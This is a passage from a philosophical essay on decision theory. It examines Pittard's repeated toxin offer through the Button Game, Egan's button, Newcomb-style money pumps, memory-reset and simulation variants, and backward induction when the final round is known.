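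In the repeated offer, the principle implies that if the agent would drink later anyway, the lasting endorsement she makes by drinking now gives her no reason to drink.

### The Button Game

Gavin and Hilda are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each room has a red button, and pressing it gives a mildly painful but harmless shock. If at least one of them presses, each wins $1 million. If neither does, they win nothing. Both are perfectly rational, and both are certain of this. If each would pay $10,000 to avoid the shock, Gavin's possible results are:

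| | Hilda presses | Hilda does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin presses | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Gavin does not press | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Pittard finds it obvious that Gavin should press. If he is right, Gavin knows that pressing is rational and that Hilda, who is in exactly the same position, will press. So Gavin is certain to win the million whatever he does. By the Difference-Making Principle, the million then gives him no reason to press, while the shock gives him a reason not to. Pressing is therefore not rational, which is a contradiction. Anyone who accepts the principle must deny that Gavin should press, but Pittard would rather reject the principle, and causal decision theory with it.

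Pittard thinks that causal decision theory gives Gavin no determinate verdict, not that it recommends leaving the button alone, because each answer undermines itself. For example, if leaving the button alone were the rational choice, Hilda would leave hers alone too, and Gavin could win $990,000 by pressing.

The gardener's case is different because the rain will fall whether or not there is any good reason to water plants, while Hilda will press only because there is good reason to press. According to Pittard, the repeated offer resembles the Button Game in this respect. If the toxin agent has a good enough reason to drink now, she will drink later for the same reason, which is why drinking now makes no difference. If this kind of redundancy does not cancel Gavin's reason to press, it should not cancel the toxin agent's reason to drink.

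### How sure can Gavin be of Hilda?

The Button Game is a two-player version of what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer is enough, volunteering is unpleasant, and each player would rather the other did it. If q is Gavin's probability that Hilda presses, pressing is worth M − c and not pressing is worth qM, so pressing is better whenever

q < 1 − c/M = 0.99.

In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2008) developed a version of causal decision theory for choices like this, where an agent's view of what she will do affects her view of what she should do. Building on Skyrms's models of deliberation, he held that a rational agent's beliefs about her own choice must be in equilibrium, meaning the values she calculates from them give her no reason to revise them. He showed that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the agent's revisions vary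 continuously with her beliefs.

Gavin can assume that Hilda is exactly as likely to press as he is. If he puts that probability at 60 per cent, pressing looks better by $390,000, so he becomes more inclined to press and more confident that she will too. Above 99 per cent, not pressing looks better and he becomes less inclined to press, so he is in equilibrium only at 99 per cent.

If they press independently, the chance that neither does is 1 in 10,000. Each can expect $990,000, the same as if both were certain to press. If the shock were so mild that each would pay only $10 to avoid it, the equilibrium would be at 99.999 per cent.

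So causal decision theory does yield an answer for the game, but not quite the one Pittard wants. Arntzenius took the 99 per cent to be how confident Gavin should be that he will press. On this view, decision theory evaluates beliefs about acts, not the acts themselves, which Arntzenius admitted was odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal miscalculates expected utilities in many cases of this kind, and tentatively prefers one that Joyce made in 2012. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks causal decision theory needs no additions. It ranks options by the agent's current beliefs, and if deliberation leaves two options tied, the agent picks one.

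None of these accounts implies that Gavin must press. But Pittard's answer is not quite the best plan for the pair. If they had to follow the same plan and could draw lots privately, they would do best to each press with 99.5 per cent probability, which is worth $990,025 to each. Pittard allows plans with more than one possible outcome, like his tennis player's mixture of shots, so he cannot object that this plan leaves the act open.

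A little doubt about Hilda would be enough to justify Gavin in pressing. Suppose each player thinks that someone who had decided to press would still fail to do so 2 per cent of the time. Gavin's probability that Hilda presses is then at most 98 per cent, so pressing is better by at least $10,000, and causal decision theory recommends it. The Difference-Making Principle does not apply, because it concerns only goods the agent is certain of. Most people who imagine the game probably picture a Hilda who might fail to press. If so, their conviction that Gavin should press may come from the thought that a mild shock is worth enduring to insure a million dollars.

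### Egan's button

Pittard says that well-known cases Andy Egan published in 2007 anticipated his doubts about the principle. In one of them, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die. He is confident that he is not a psychopath, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thought pressing was clearly irrational, and objected that causal decision theory recommends it.

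Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents* gives pressing a utility of −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and gives not pressing a utility of 0 either way. If Paul thinks there is a 1 per cent chance he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of 9. But deciding to press would convince him that he was one, and pressing would then have an expected utility of −90.

Armendt replies that Egan takes advice based on Paul's initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Once Paul expects to press, causal decision theory recommends that he refrain. Schwarz adds that Paul cannot settle on refraining either, because he would then be confident that pressing was safe. His only stable state is to be 90 per cent inclined to refrain and 10 per cent inclined to press, where both options have an expected utility of 0.

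Bales reaches a firmer verdict by treating intentions as the agent's options. In his version, pressing the button deactivates murderous androids and would kill Lil if she is one. If she formed the intention to press, she would become almost certain that she was an android. Her life would then be at stake, whereas before, she stood to lose only the modest benefit of getting rid of the androids. Under Bales's rule about stakes, she should reconsider, and she then decides not to press. She should not reconsider again, because much less is now at stake.

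Bales does not discuss the Button Game, but his account appears to yield Pittard's answer. Suppose Gavin at first thinks Hilda is as likely as not to press. Pressing is then better by $490,000, so he forms the intention to press. This makes him confident that she will press too, and his own shock now looks like a waste of $10,000. But that is much less than the $490,000 initially at stake, so he should not reconsider, and he presses. A causal decision theorist who shares Bales's view of intentions can therefore agree with Pittard about Gavin while keeping the Difference-Making Principle.

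Arif Ahmed has written a book defending evidential decision theory, but he does not think Egan's cases support it. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that they count against causal decision theory only if Newcomb's problem has already refuted it. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* similarly defends the theory by appealing to what its supporters already accept about Newcomb's problem.

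In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed argued that Egan's intuition leads to circular preferences. Schwarz reconstructs the argument with a second button, B, which does the same as the original button, A, but carries a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence of psychopathy. Pressing B seems better than doing nothing. Pressing A is better than pressing B, because it has the same effect without the fee. So if doing nothing is better than pressing A, the preferences are circular.

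Schwarz answers that the value of pressing A depends on the alternatives. If Paul has to choose between A and B, he expects to press A and concludes that he is a psychopath, so pressing A is worth −90. If he can do nothing instead, he will probably do that, and pressing A is worth 0. Likewise, the value of Gavin's press depends on how likely Hilda is to press, which he can judge only by considering the choice they both face.

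Pittard explains that Egan's case does not strictly refute the Difference-Making Principle, because Paul is only highly confident that he is not a psychopath. If Paul were certain, Pittard says, it would arguably be rational to press, because on standard models of belief no evidence can lower a certainty. The same point raises a problem for the Button Game, where Gavin is supposed to be certain that Hilda will press. If no evidence could lower that certainty, he could leave his button alone and still be sure of the million. An evidential decision theorist would agree, since on that assumption not pressing would be no evidence that Hilda had failed to press. So if the case as described is a problem for causal decision theory, it is also a problem for evidential decision theory, its main rival.

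### A theory in between

Pittard does not say which theory should replace causal decision theory. He mentions proposals by Dorothy Edgington and Ralph Wedgwood that lie between the causal and evidential theories and imply that Gavin should press.

Wedgwood's theory gives each state of the world a benchmark, such as the average value of the options in that state. An act's score in a state is its value there minus the benchmark, and the agent weights these scores by the probability of each state *given that act*. These probabilities are evidential, but the states must be ones she cannot affect.

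In the Button Game, pressing is $5,000 below average if Hilda presses and $495,000 above average if she does not. The figures are reversed for not pressing. Suppose Gavin thinks Hilda is 99.9 per cent likely to press if he does, and 10 per cent likely if he doesn't. Pressing then scores −$4,500 and not pressing scores −$445,000, so he presses. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always $500 above average, so Wedgwood sides with causal decision theorists.

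The same calculation applies to the toxin. Suppose drinking now would not change what the agent does later. Refusing is then $5,000 above average whether her later selves would drink or refuse, so Wedgwood's theory recommends refusing whatever probabilities she uses. Pittard could therefore adopt this theory and get the answer he wants about Gavin, but the agent would still never drink.

| | Button Game | Egan's button | Repeated offer, if drinking now does not affect later choices |
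|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, with a strong evidential link | Press | Refrain | Drink |
| CDT with beliefs in equilibrium | 99% likely to press | 10% likely to press | Refuse |
| CDT with Bales's view of intentions | Press | Refrain | Refuse |
| Wedgwood's theory | Press | Refrain | Refuse |

### From the button to the vial

The Button Game differs from the repeated offer because Gavin can win the money by himself. The following table shows how much each agent would gain or lose by acting, depending on what the other player, or the agent's later selves, would do. It assumes a continuation probability of 0.9.

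| The other player or later selves would | Gavin presses | The toxin agent drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Act, whatever happens now | $10,000 worse | $10,000 worse |
| Not act, whatever happens now | $990,000 better | $10,000 worse |
| Act only if the present agent acts | Impossible, as the players are isolated | $4,445,000 better |

It is hard to maintain that pressing is irrational in the Button Game, because if it were, Hilda would not press, and Gavin would then have an excellent reason to press. The conclusion that the agent should refuse the toxin does not undermine itself in this way. If drinking is irrational, her later selves will refuse, and drinking now will only make her ill.

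One can test the analogy by changing the game so that Gavin wins the million if and only if Hilda presses, and Hilda wins if and only if Gavin presses. They are as rational as before and still in identical positions, so if pressing is rational, each can still be certain that the other will press. But pressing his own button now only gives Gavin a shock. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason alike, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether to cooperate in it. It is no longer obvious that Gavin should press, and this version matches the repeated offer more closely than the original game does.

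Unlike Gavin in the modified game, Pittard's agent might influence her later selves by drinking, since this could lead to a lasting endorsement. If her later selves would drink only because of that endorsement, she is in the last row of the table, and a causal decision theorist can recommend drinking without giving up any principle. If they would refuse anyway, the endorsement doesn't change what they do.

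So Pittard needs the case in which the agent's later selves would drink anyway and the endorsement is a redundant cause of their drinking. Without the Difference-Making Principle, a causal decision theorist cannot show that a redundant cause never provides a reason to act, but it does not follow that the endorsement provides one. Pittard's evidence that some redundant causes matter is that Gavin should press even though Hilda will. But Gavin's press would have won the money if Hilda had not pressed, whereas the toxin agent's drink would not win her anything if her later selves were going to refuse regardless.

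Pittard could reply that whether a redundant cause provides a reason depends on why it is redundant, and that it can do so if the good is certain only because acting is reasonable. But suppose that Hilda presses first and a light in Gavin's room shows him that she has. Gavin should clearly not press the button, even though Hilda pressed because it was reasonable to do so. Pittard might answer that Gavin's position is no longer the same as Hilda's, but he would then have to explain why the toxin agent and her later selves, who also act one after another, are in the same position in the relevant sense.

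Even after rejecting the principle, Pittard therefore still has to show that the endorsement gives the agent a reason to drink even though it would not change any later choice, and the Button Game doesn't establish that.

### Losing money over a series of choices

Causal agents who expect their record not to affect their later choices finish the repeated offer with nothing. This might count against causal decision theory even without the Button Game, but some other series of choices favour causal agents. In an example from *No Regrets*, Mary must repeatedly choose between two bets on baseball games that the Yankees win 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each choice, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

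An evidential agent who hears that she will win her bet prefers winning $2 to winning $1, so she bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2 and again bets on the Red Sox. She loses an average of 70 cents per game. A causal agent whose probabilities are about which team will win bets on the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents per game.

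In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that the debate continues even though causal agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. They look for a worse result, in which a causal agent loses money when he could have walked away. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. She has already put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75 per cent accurate.

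Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25 per cent chance of containing money, so he loses 25 cents on average. But the seller has filled at least one box, so the probabilities the buyer gives to each box being full before he chooses must add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore seems to him at least 50 per cent likely to contain $3, which makes it worth $1.50 or more. Because he cannot now affect what is inside, causal decision theory recommends buying it.

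An extra offer makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by turning down both offers.

The causal agent might toss a coin to decide which box to buy, which would earn him 50 cents on average if the seller could not predict the result. But she could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicted that he would toss a coin, and then no choice would be stable. Arntzenius's proof that there is always an equilibrium does not cover predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly when the agent becomes undecided, and he doubted that such a predictor was physically possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable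 as any other. They add that the seller can profit with any accuracy better than chance, and that people are quite predictable. For example, one computer program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

Some modifications might rescue causal decision theory. If an agent acted on Tuesday according to the plan she would have chosen on Monday, she would not pay to cancel the sale. But she would still buy a box if the seller made only the Tuesday offer. Another agent might have no precise probabilities for the boxes and judge each purchase by the least favourable estimate. She would buy neither box, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

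This is a more serious charge than the one Pittard makes. The toxin agent who always refuses loses nothing. Her preferences change over time, since she would like to bind herself before a toss and be released after heads. But Oesterheld and Conitzer think such changes are easier to defend if something relevant happens in between, and here the coin has landed. They find the buyer's inconsistency harder to excuse because nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

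Ahmed has argued that causal decision theorists cannot consistently shrug off losses over a sequence. They take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because nobody should choose an act that she knows to be worse for her than some particular alternative. Ahmed thinks that the same should hold for sequences of acts, and he devised a case, "Newcomb Insurance", in which causal agents break this rule. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. After choosing, she must bet on whether the prediction was correct:

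| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets it was correct | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both, bets it was correct | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

She trusts the predictor, so once she has made a definite choice of boxes, she bets that the prediction was correct. But whatever the prediction was, the fourth row is better than the first, and the second is better than the third. Whichever boxes she takes, she knows of another sequence that would have left her $50 richer.

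In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her future acts like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma also know of a combination that would have been better for both, but neither could have brought it about alone. He concedes that this is puzzling in Newcomb Insurance, where the agent's desires stay the same and she learns nothing relevant between her two choices. His preferred version of causal decision theory still has her take one box and bet that the prediction was correct.

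Schwarz's reply also covers a toxin agent who refuses every vial, if she really cannot influence her later selves. She may not need that reply, because Ahmed's rule rules out only sequences that the agent *knows* to be worse than an alternative, and when she has a vial in front of her, she does not know that always drinking would leave her richer. With δ at 0.9, there is an 18 per cent chance that the coin will never land tails again, in which case every vial she drinks from now on will be a pure loss.

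## What if the agent cannot remember earlier rounds?

Drinking now might make the toxin agent more likely to drink later, through habit, a lasting endorsement or a record that her later selves rely on. In a footnote, Pittard describes a version of the repeated offer that removes all three. The agent has time to drink if the coin lands heads. Then the billionaire erases her memory of the toss and resets her brain (and her soul, if she has one) to its state just before the toss. She knows that he will do this after every toss.

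### Drinking with no effect on later rounds

The agent could learn something about earlier rounds from a note in her pocket or from her bank balance. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) rule out such external aids in their study of how people with faulty memories should choose, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Suppose the agent has none.

A causal agent who cannot remember earlier rounds refuses to drink. Drinking would make her ill and could not influence any later choice. She cannot plan to base her choices on her record, because she would not know it in later rounds. Pittard grants that a theory which ranks acts by their effects gives her no reason to drink here. His own argument for drinking doesn't apply either, since it relies on an endorsement that outlasts the act. Rejecting the Difference-Making Principle would not help him, because drinking now is no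 longer even a redundant cause of drinking later.

The evidential argument still holds, and the memory reset even strengthens it. Every vial is like the first to her, so her earlier drinks can't weaken the evidence that a new one provides. If she starts with some doubt about what her reasoning favours, she has the same doubt in every round, and drinking is always good evidence about the later rounds. It is also good evidence that she received payments she has forgotten.

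Resetting her memory changes what the policy-evidential agent, who treats her whole plan as evidence, does. With her memory intact, she preferred in each round to leave the current vial and drink all the later ones, so she never drank. But a plan must prescribe the same action in situations she cannot tell apart, so after the reset she can no longer plan to skip only the current vial, and she drinks it.

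An updateless agent drinks with or without the reset, because a policy of drinking, judged before each toss, is still worth $495,000 per round. Someone who thinks drinking is sensible in the ordinary repeated offer but pointless after a reset is probably relying on the drink to have some effect.

### Real or simulated?

As with the single toss, a causal agent could still have a reason to drink because she might be a simulation. The strength of that reason depends on how likely she is to be simulated. Suppose that whenever the coin lands tails, the billionaire runs an exact simulation of her to find out what she would have done on heads. The simulated agent seems to see the coin land heads and to have a vial in front of her, so an agent who faces a vial cannot tell whether she is the real agent after heads or the simulated one after tails.

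Someone has to choose exactly once on each side of the coin, so each possibility has a probability of one half. If she is real, drinking costs her $10,000. If she is simulated, drinking causes the billionaire to pay the real agent $1,000,000. The causal value of drinking is therefore

½ × M − ½ × c = (M − c)/2 = $495,000,

and refusing is worth nothing. The causal agent drinks.

This is also the value of the updateless agent's policy, but the causal agent can reach it without setting aside anything she has learned. She is not sure that the coin landed heads, because if she were simulated, it would only *seem* to have done so. Her calculation does not include later rounds, so she would drink even if the billionaire made the offer only once.

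Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) present the same argument for Newcomb's problem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, and credit it to Radford Neal, Scott Aaronson and others. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the predictor's simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both.

The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. If she cared only about herself, nothing she did as a simulation would benefit her, so she should choose as if she were real. A causal agent would then refuse. *When to take one box, when to take two* calls such indifference bizarre, partly because she never knows that she isn't the real agent. It also doubts that the attitude is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would not care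 about her own future.

That seems too quick, because most people distinguish between their own future and that of somebody very like them. But with these stakes, she only needs to value the real agent's money just over 1 per cent as much as she would value her own.

### Counting the choices

The probabilities were easy to assign because there was one choice whichever way the coin landed. Suppose instead that the billionaire runs the simulation before every toss and ignores the result if the coin lands heads. There are now two choices if the coin lands heads, one simulated and one real, but only a simulated one if it lands tails.

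This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and make her forget any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give each result when she wakes. *Halfers* keep the probability of each result at one half and divide it equally among the wakings that follow that result. *Thirders* give each of the three possible wakings a probability of one third.

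In the toxin case, a halfer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she is real and a one-in-two chance that she is the simulation whose choice counts. A thirder puts both chances at one in three. For a causal agent, drinking is then worth

- ½M − ¼c = $497,500 if she is a halfer
- ⅓M − ⅓c = $330,000 if she is a thirder.

She drinks either way. But suppose the toxin were so unpleasant that she would pay $1.5 million to avoid it. A policy of drinking would then lose $250,000 on average. The causal halfer would still drink, because she would value drinking at $125,000. The causal thirder would value it at about −$167,000 and refuse, which is the better policy.

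Thirding can cause the error for evidential agents. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), the agent chooses once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Choosing "left" pays $5 on heads, and choosing "right" pays $2 each time on tails. Before the toss, a policy of choosing left is worth $2.50 and one of choosing right is worth $2. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of two thirds because it contains two choices. She also counts both $2 payments, because choosing right now is evidence that she chooses right both times. The second choice is therefore counted twice, in the probability of tails and in the payoff. She values right at ⅔ × $4 = $2.67 and left at ⅓ × $5 = $1.67, so she picks the worse policy.

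Piccione and Rubinstein considered both rules reasonable and had no firm view about which was right. The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends combining halfing with evidential decision theory and cites a bet, devised by the philosopher R. A. Briggs, on which an evidential thirder is certain to lose.

### What causal decision theory can endorse

Thirding led the causal agent to the better policy in the toxin case, and this reflects a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a version of it, and Jessica Taylor stated it for updateless decision theory in 2016. It says that in settings without memory, a causal agent can endorse every optimal updateless policy, provided that she assigns probabilities to where she might be by the rule

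P(s) = N(s) / Σ N(s′).

N(s) is the expected number of times that situation s arises if she follows the policy, and the sum covers every situation she cannot tell apart from s. The rule is called generalised thirding or the self-indication assumption. She can *endorse* a policy if no act has better expected effects now than the one the policy prescribes, assuming she follows the policy every other time she has to choose.

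To see why the result holds, suppose she becomes very slightly more likely to drink each time she faces a vial. We can find how much this changes the value of her policy by taking the effect of drinking in each situation separately, multiplying it by how often that situation arises, and adding up the results. A causal agent adds up the same effects, but weights them by the probability that she is in each situation, which under the rule is proportional to how often that situation arises. So if drinking had better expected effects than what the policy prescribed, drinking slightly more often would improve the policy, and it could not have been the best one.

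This reasoning covers only slight changes, so "can endorse" is a weaker claim than "will choose". Suppose the billionaire runs two simulations on tails and pays only if both drink. By the rule, the agent has a one-in-three chance of being real and a two-in-three chance of being simulated. If she expects to drink on every other occasion, drinking now is worth (2M − c)/3, or about $663,000, on average. If she expects to refuse on every other occasion, drinking now cannot earn her the money and costs her c/3, or about $3,300, on average.

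Causal decision theory can therefore endorse always drinking, which is worth $495,000 before the toss, and also never drinking, which is worth nothing. An updateless agent compares the two policies as wholes and drinks. A causal agent's choice depends on what she expects herself to do, as it did when her later selves could base their choices on her record. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the policies that causal agents can endorse as "first-order" optima, meaning they pass a test for small changes but need not be the best available.

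The result also assumes that the agent can choose at random, independently on each occasion. Suppose the billionaire runs three simulations and bases the payment on what most of them do, as a predictor does in one of the cases in *When to take one box, when to take two*. If the agent is certain to drink on every other occasion, her choice as a simulation cannot change the majority, and drinking as the real agent only makes her ill. She would refuse, so causal decision theory cannot endorse always drinking.

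The best policy is to drink with a probability of about 99.83 per cent. This is worth about $4 more than always drinking because the real agent occasionally avoids the illness. Causal decision theory can endorse this policy, since there is now a small chance that her vote decides the outcome. If she could not randomize, her best policy would be to always drink, but causal decision theory would not endorse it.

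### Payers who do not simulate

If the billionaire instead consults a brain scan or a table of statistics, only one person ever faces a vial, and the causal agent can be sure she is that person.

*When to take one box, when to take two* describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor forecasts choices in Newcomb's problem with 80 per cent accuracy. The residents don't know the predictor's method, which may rely on church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The paper argues that they should take both boxes, since their choices cannot affect any of these. Similarly, if the toxin billionaire relied on bowling scores, a causal agent would refuse to drink, however many rounds he offered.

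The same work argues that predicting a person near-perfectly would require simulating her thoughts in detail, since a stray memory or a broken pencil could change her mind. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person, and nobody knows whether an approximate copy would be good enough for prediction. If the argument is right, Pittard's billionaire, who never makes a mistake, might seem to need such a simulation.

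But Pittard's agent is perfectly rational, so the billionaire could predict her choice by working out what rationality requires, without simulating anyone's experience. Even if he did simulate her, an agent who believed that simulations are not conscious could infer from her own consciousness that she was real.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with a prediction even if it is not a simulation. If who she is depends only on how she behaves, something certain to match her choice could count as a copy of her. They therefore extend the thirding rule to give weight to anything whose behaviour depends on her policy, with more weight the stronger the dependence. They prove that a causal agent who uses the extended rule can endorse the best policy whenever the dependence is smooth. If a predictor's behaviour can change abruptly, no rule that meets two modest conditions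 works in every case. The conditions are that the rule gives the agent some chance of being any exact copy of her that might exist, and no chance of being in a situation that never arises.

They say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. Someone who already thinks the agent should drink may welcome such beliefs. But a causal decision theorist who thinks she should refuse has been given little reason to believe that she might be an entry in the billionaire's table of bowling scores.

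## What happens when the last round or the worst toxin is known?

Evidential decision theory and Pittard's idea of a lasting endorsement both give the agent a reason to drink only because more rounds may follow. Suppose the billionaire announces at the start that he will toss the coin exactly 100 times. If toss 100 lands heads, the agent has a vial in front of her and no later round in which to win more money.

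An evidential agent then values drinking at −$10,000 and refusing at $0. Drinking might be evidence of what she would have done in earlier rounds, but she has already seen what the billionaire paid her for those. Pittard's agent refuses too, because her endorsement cannot affect rounds that will never take place. She wins nothing if toss 100 lands tails, because she would refuse on heads.

Pittard sees the same difficulty for God. Suppose God knows that a choice is the last for which anyone will bear serious responsibility. If the person chooses badly, God has no future reason to let the harm happen, so God prevents it. But then the person was never responsible for averting it, which contradicts the supposition. Pittard concludes that God can never know that a choice is the last of this kind.

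This appears to rule out serious responsibility for more than a known last choice. If God knew in advance that people would make exactly a billion such choices, God could work out which, if any, would be the last to carry serious responsibility. So none of them could carry it.

### Working back from the end

The same conclusion follows for the toxin agent, one toss at a time. When toss 99 lands heads, the only payment still to come depends on what she would do with vial 100, and she would refuse it, so she gains nothing by drinking vial 99. The same reasoning then applies to vial 98, and so on back to the first. She wins nothing in 100 rounds, although a policy of drinking on every toss except the last would have been worth $49,005,000 at the start.

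Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It requires more assumptions the further back it goes:

- At toss 100, she must know that this is the last toss and choose rationally.
- At toss 99, she must also be certain that she would refuse at toss 100, even if she had just drunk.
- At toss 98, she must be certain that she would still have that certainty at toss 99, even if she had just drunk. Each earlier toss adds another layer.

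Critics object to the words "even if she had just drunk". If the argument is right, drinking at toss 99 is irrational, so it is unclear why she would still be certain of choosing rationally at toss 100. Rabinowicz remarks in *Grappling With the Centipede* that a long stretch of irrational play may weaken a player's own disposition to be rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, make a similar complaint about backward induction for a single agent. They exempt problems in which the recommended move always ends the agent's choices. The toxin agent's problem is not exempt, because the billionaire keeps tossing the coin after she refuses.

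Howard Sobel's *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993) traces the dispute to two readings of the assumption that players are rational. It might mean only that they *will* choose rationally, which leaves open what they would do if they had made a mistake. Or it might mean that they *would* choose rationally whatever had happened before, and backward induction works on this second reading.

The difference matters more to an evidential agent than to a causal one. A causal agent at toss 99 asks what would happen if she drank. If her reasoning would stay intact, she would still refuse at toss 100. An evidential agent asks what she should expect on learning that she had drunk, and she might take it as a sign that she does not reason as she thought. If drinking at toss 99 raised her estimate of the probability that she would drink at toss 100 by more than 2.02 percentage points, drinking would be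 the better choice. The induction works for her only if she regards a drink at toss 99 as an isolated lapse.

However, doubts about what she would do after drinking may not be enough to make her start drinking. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* reconstructs the reasoning for two players from a weaker assumption, that they do not believe they will be irrational later. On this account, a person who has made a decision may presume that she will act on it until she has grounds to think otherwise. If the toxin agent decides at the start to refuse every vial, refusing the first few gives her no grounds to doubt that she will refuse the rest.

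Gauthier's test for policies looks more promising, because it counts past gains. An agent who has already won a million dollars from her policy of drinking can drink vial 100 and still be better off than if she had never had the policy. But to win her first million, she must be willing to drink when she has won nothing. If she has still won nothing at toss 100, she would refuse, since drinking would leave her worse off than having no policy. So at toss 99, if she has won nothing, she can expect no later gains and would refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier toss, so she never wins her first million.

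### A little doubt

Backward induction also implies that two rational players should defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma whose length they know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people do not do this. In long games of known length, they play much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about one player could explain cooperation even when the last round is known. Suppose one player thinks there is a slight chance that the other can only play "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. If the other player is free to choose, she gains by acting as though she can only play tit for tat, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal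 that she has a choice.

They proved that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. For example, let mutual cooperation pay 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. If the doubt is 1 per cent, their formula implies that nobody defects until at most 703 rounds remain, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. (This holds for equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, and the true number may be much smaller.)

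The toxin agent has no opponent to impress, but she may have doubts about herself. Suppose that after each vial there is a 1 per cent chance that she will stop deliberating and do the same with every later vial as she did with that one. If k tosses remain, drinking now gains her

0.01 × k × $495,000 = $4,950k

on average. This exceeds $10,000 if at least three tosses remain. So in a series of 100, she has a reason to drink on each of the first 97 tosses, and in a series of 1,000, on each of the first 997. A causal agent has the same reason, because here drinking now really does affect what she does later.

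Wolfgang Spohn would not be satisfied with this. He argues in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that if cooperation is reasonable for people like us, it should be even more reasonable for perfectly rational players, without depending on gaps in their rationality. This objection is serious for Pittard because the God of his theodicy is perfectly rational and could hardly fall into a habit of letting people come to harm.

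Spohn himself proposes that a player who sees that her preferences will trap her should change them for that reason. On his account, the agent in Kavka's puzzle would come to value drinking enough to intend to drink, and would then drink even after reconsidering. If she could change her preferences this way in the repeated offer, she would drink the last vial too. But the proposal invites the objection MacIntosh faced, that she profits from wanting to drink and gets nothing from drinking.

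### Not knowing which round is last

Pittard prefers to deny that the last round is known. Perhaps a free or random process determines which choice is last, and not even God can predict it. For the same reason, his billionaire makes the offer an indefinite number of times.

An agent who doesn't know the exact number of rounds can still reason by backward induction if she knows an upper limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this observation seems to originate with Kavka, in work published the same year as his toxin puzzle. If the agent is certain there will be no more than 1,000 tosses, she knows she would refuse at toss 1,000 if the series got that far. She would therefore refuse at toss 999, and so on back to the first. Such limits are easy to find. For example, a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve the same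 customer more than a trillion times.

Neal Becker and Ann Cudd pointed out that the argument works without a limit on the number of rounds, as long as the chance of another round eventually becomes very small and stays small. For the toxin agent, drinking cannot be worthwhile once she expects fewer than about 0.02 further tosses. If she knows when that point will come, the induction can start there. The encyclopedia replies that this requires people to know an implausible amount about their own futures. The shopkeeper and his customer would have to work out, years ahead, the day on which their future dealings would become worth too little to justify honesty.

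An agent whose chance of another round is always 0.9 avoids both arguments, because she can expect nine more tosses however many there have been. No mortal agent's chance stays exactly constant. But an agent who does not know how her chances will decline, and cannot rule out one more round, has no definite point from which to reason backwards.

With two players, much less uncertainty is needed. *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* (Neyman, 1999) showed that they can cooperate even if each almost certainly knows the exact number of rounds and is never wrong by more than a fixed margin. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) likewise found that cooperation can survive when each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end. Both results depend on a player being unsure what the other knows. The toxin agent's later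 selves remember what she knows now. Being unsure whether there will be 99 tosses or 100 therefore does not help her, because she still knows there will be no more than 100.

An evidential agent would do better if she lost count of the tosses. If the billionaire resets her memory after every toss, she cannot tell the last vial from any other. She would then drink even if she knew that there were only two tosses, because drinking would be evidence that she would also drink on the other toss, and that toss is worth $495,000 to someone who would drink.

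### Twenty choices tied for last

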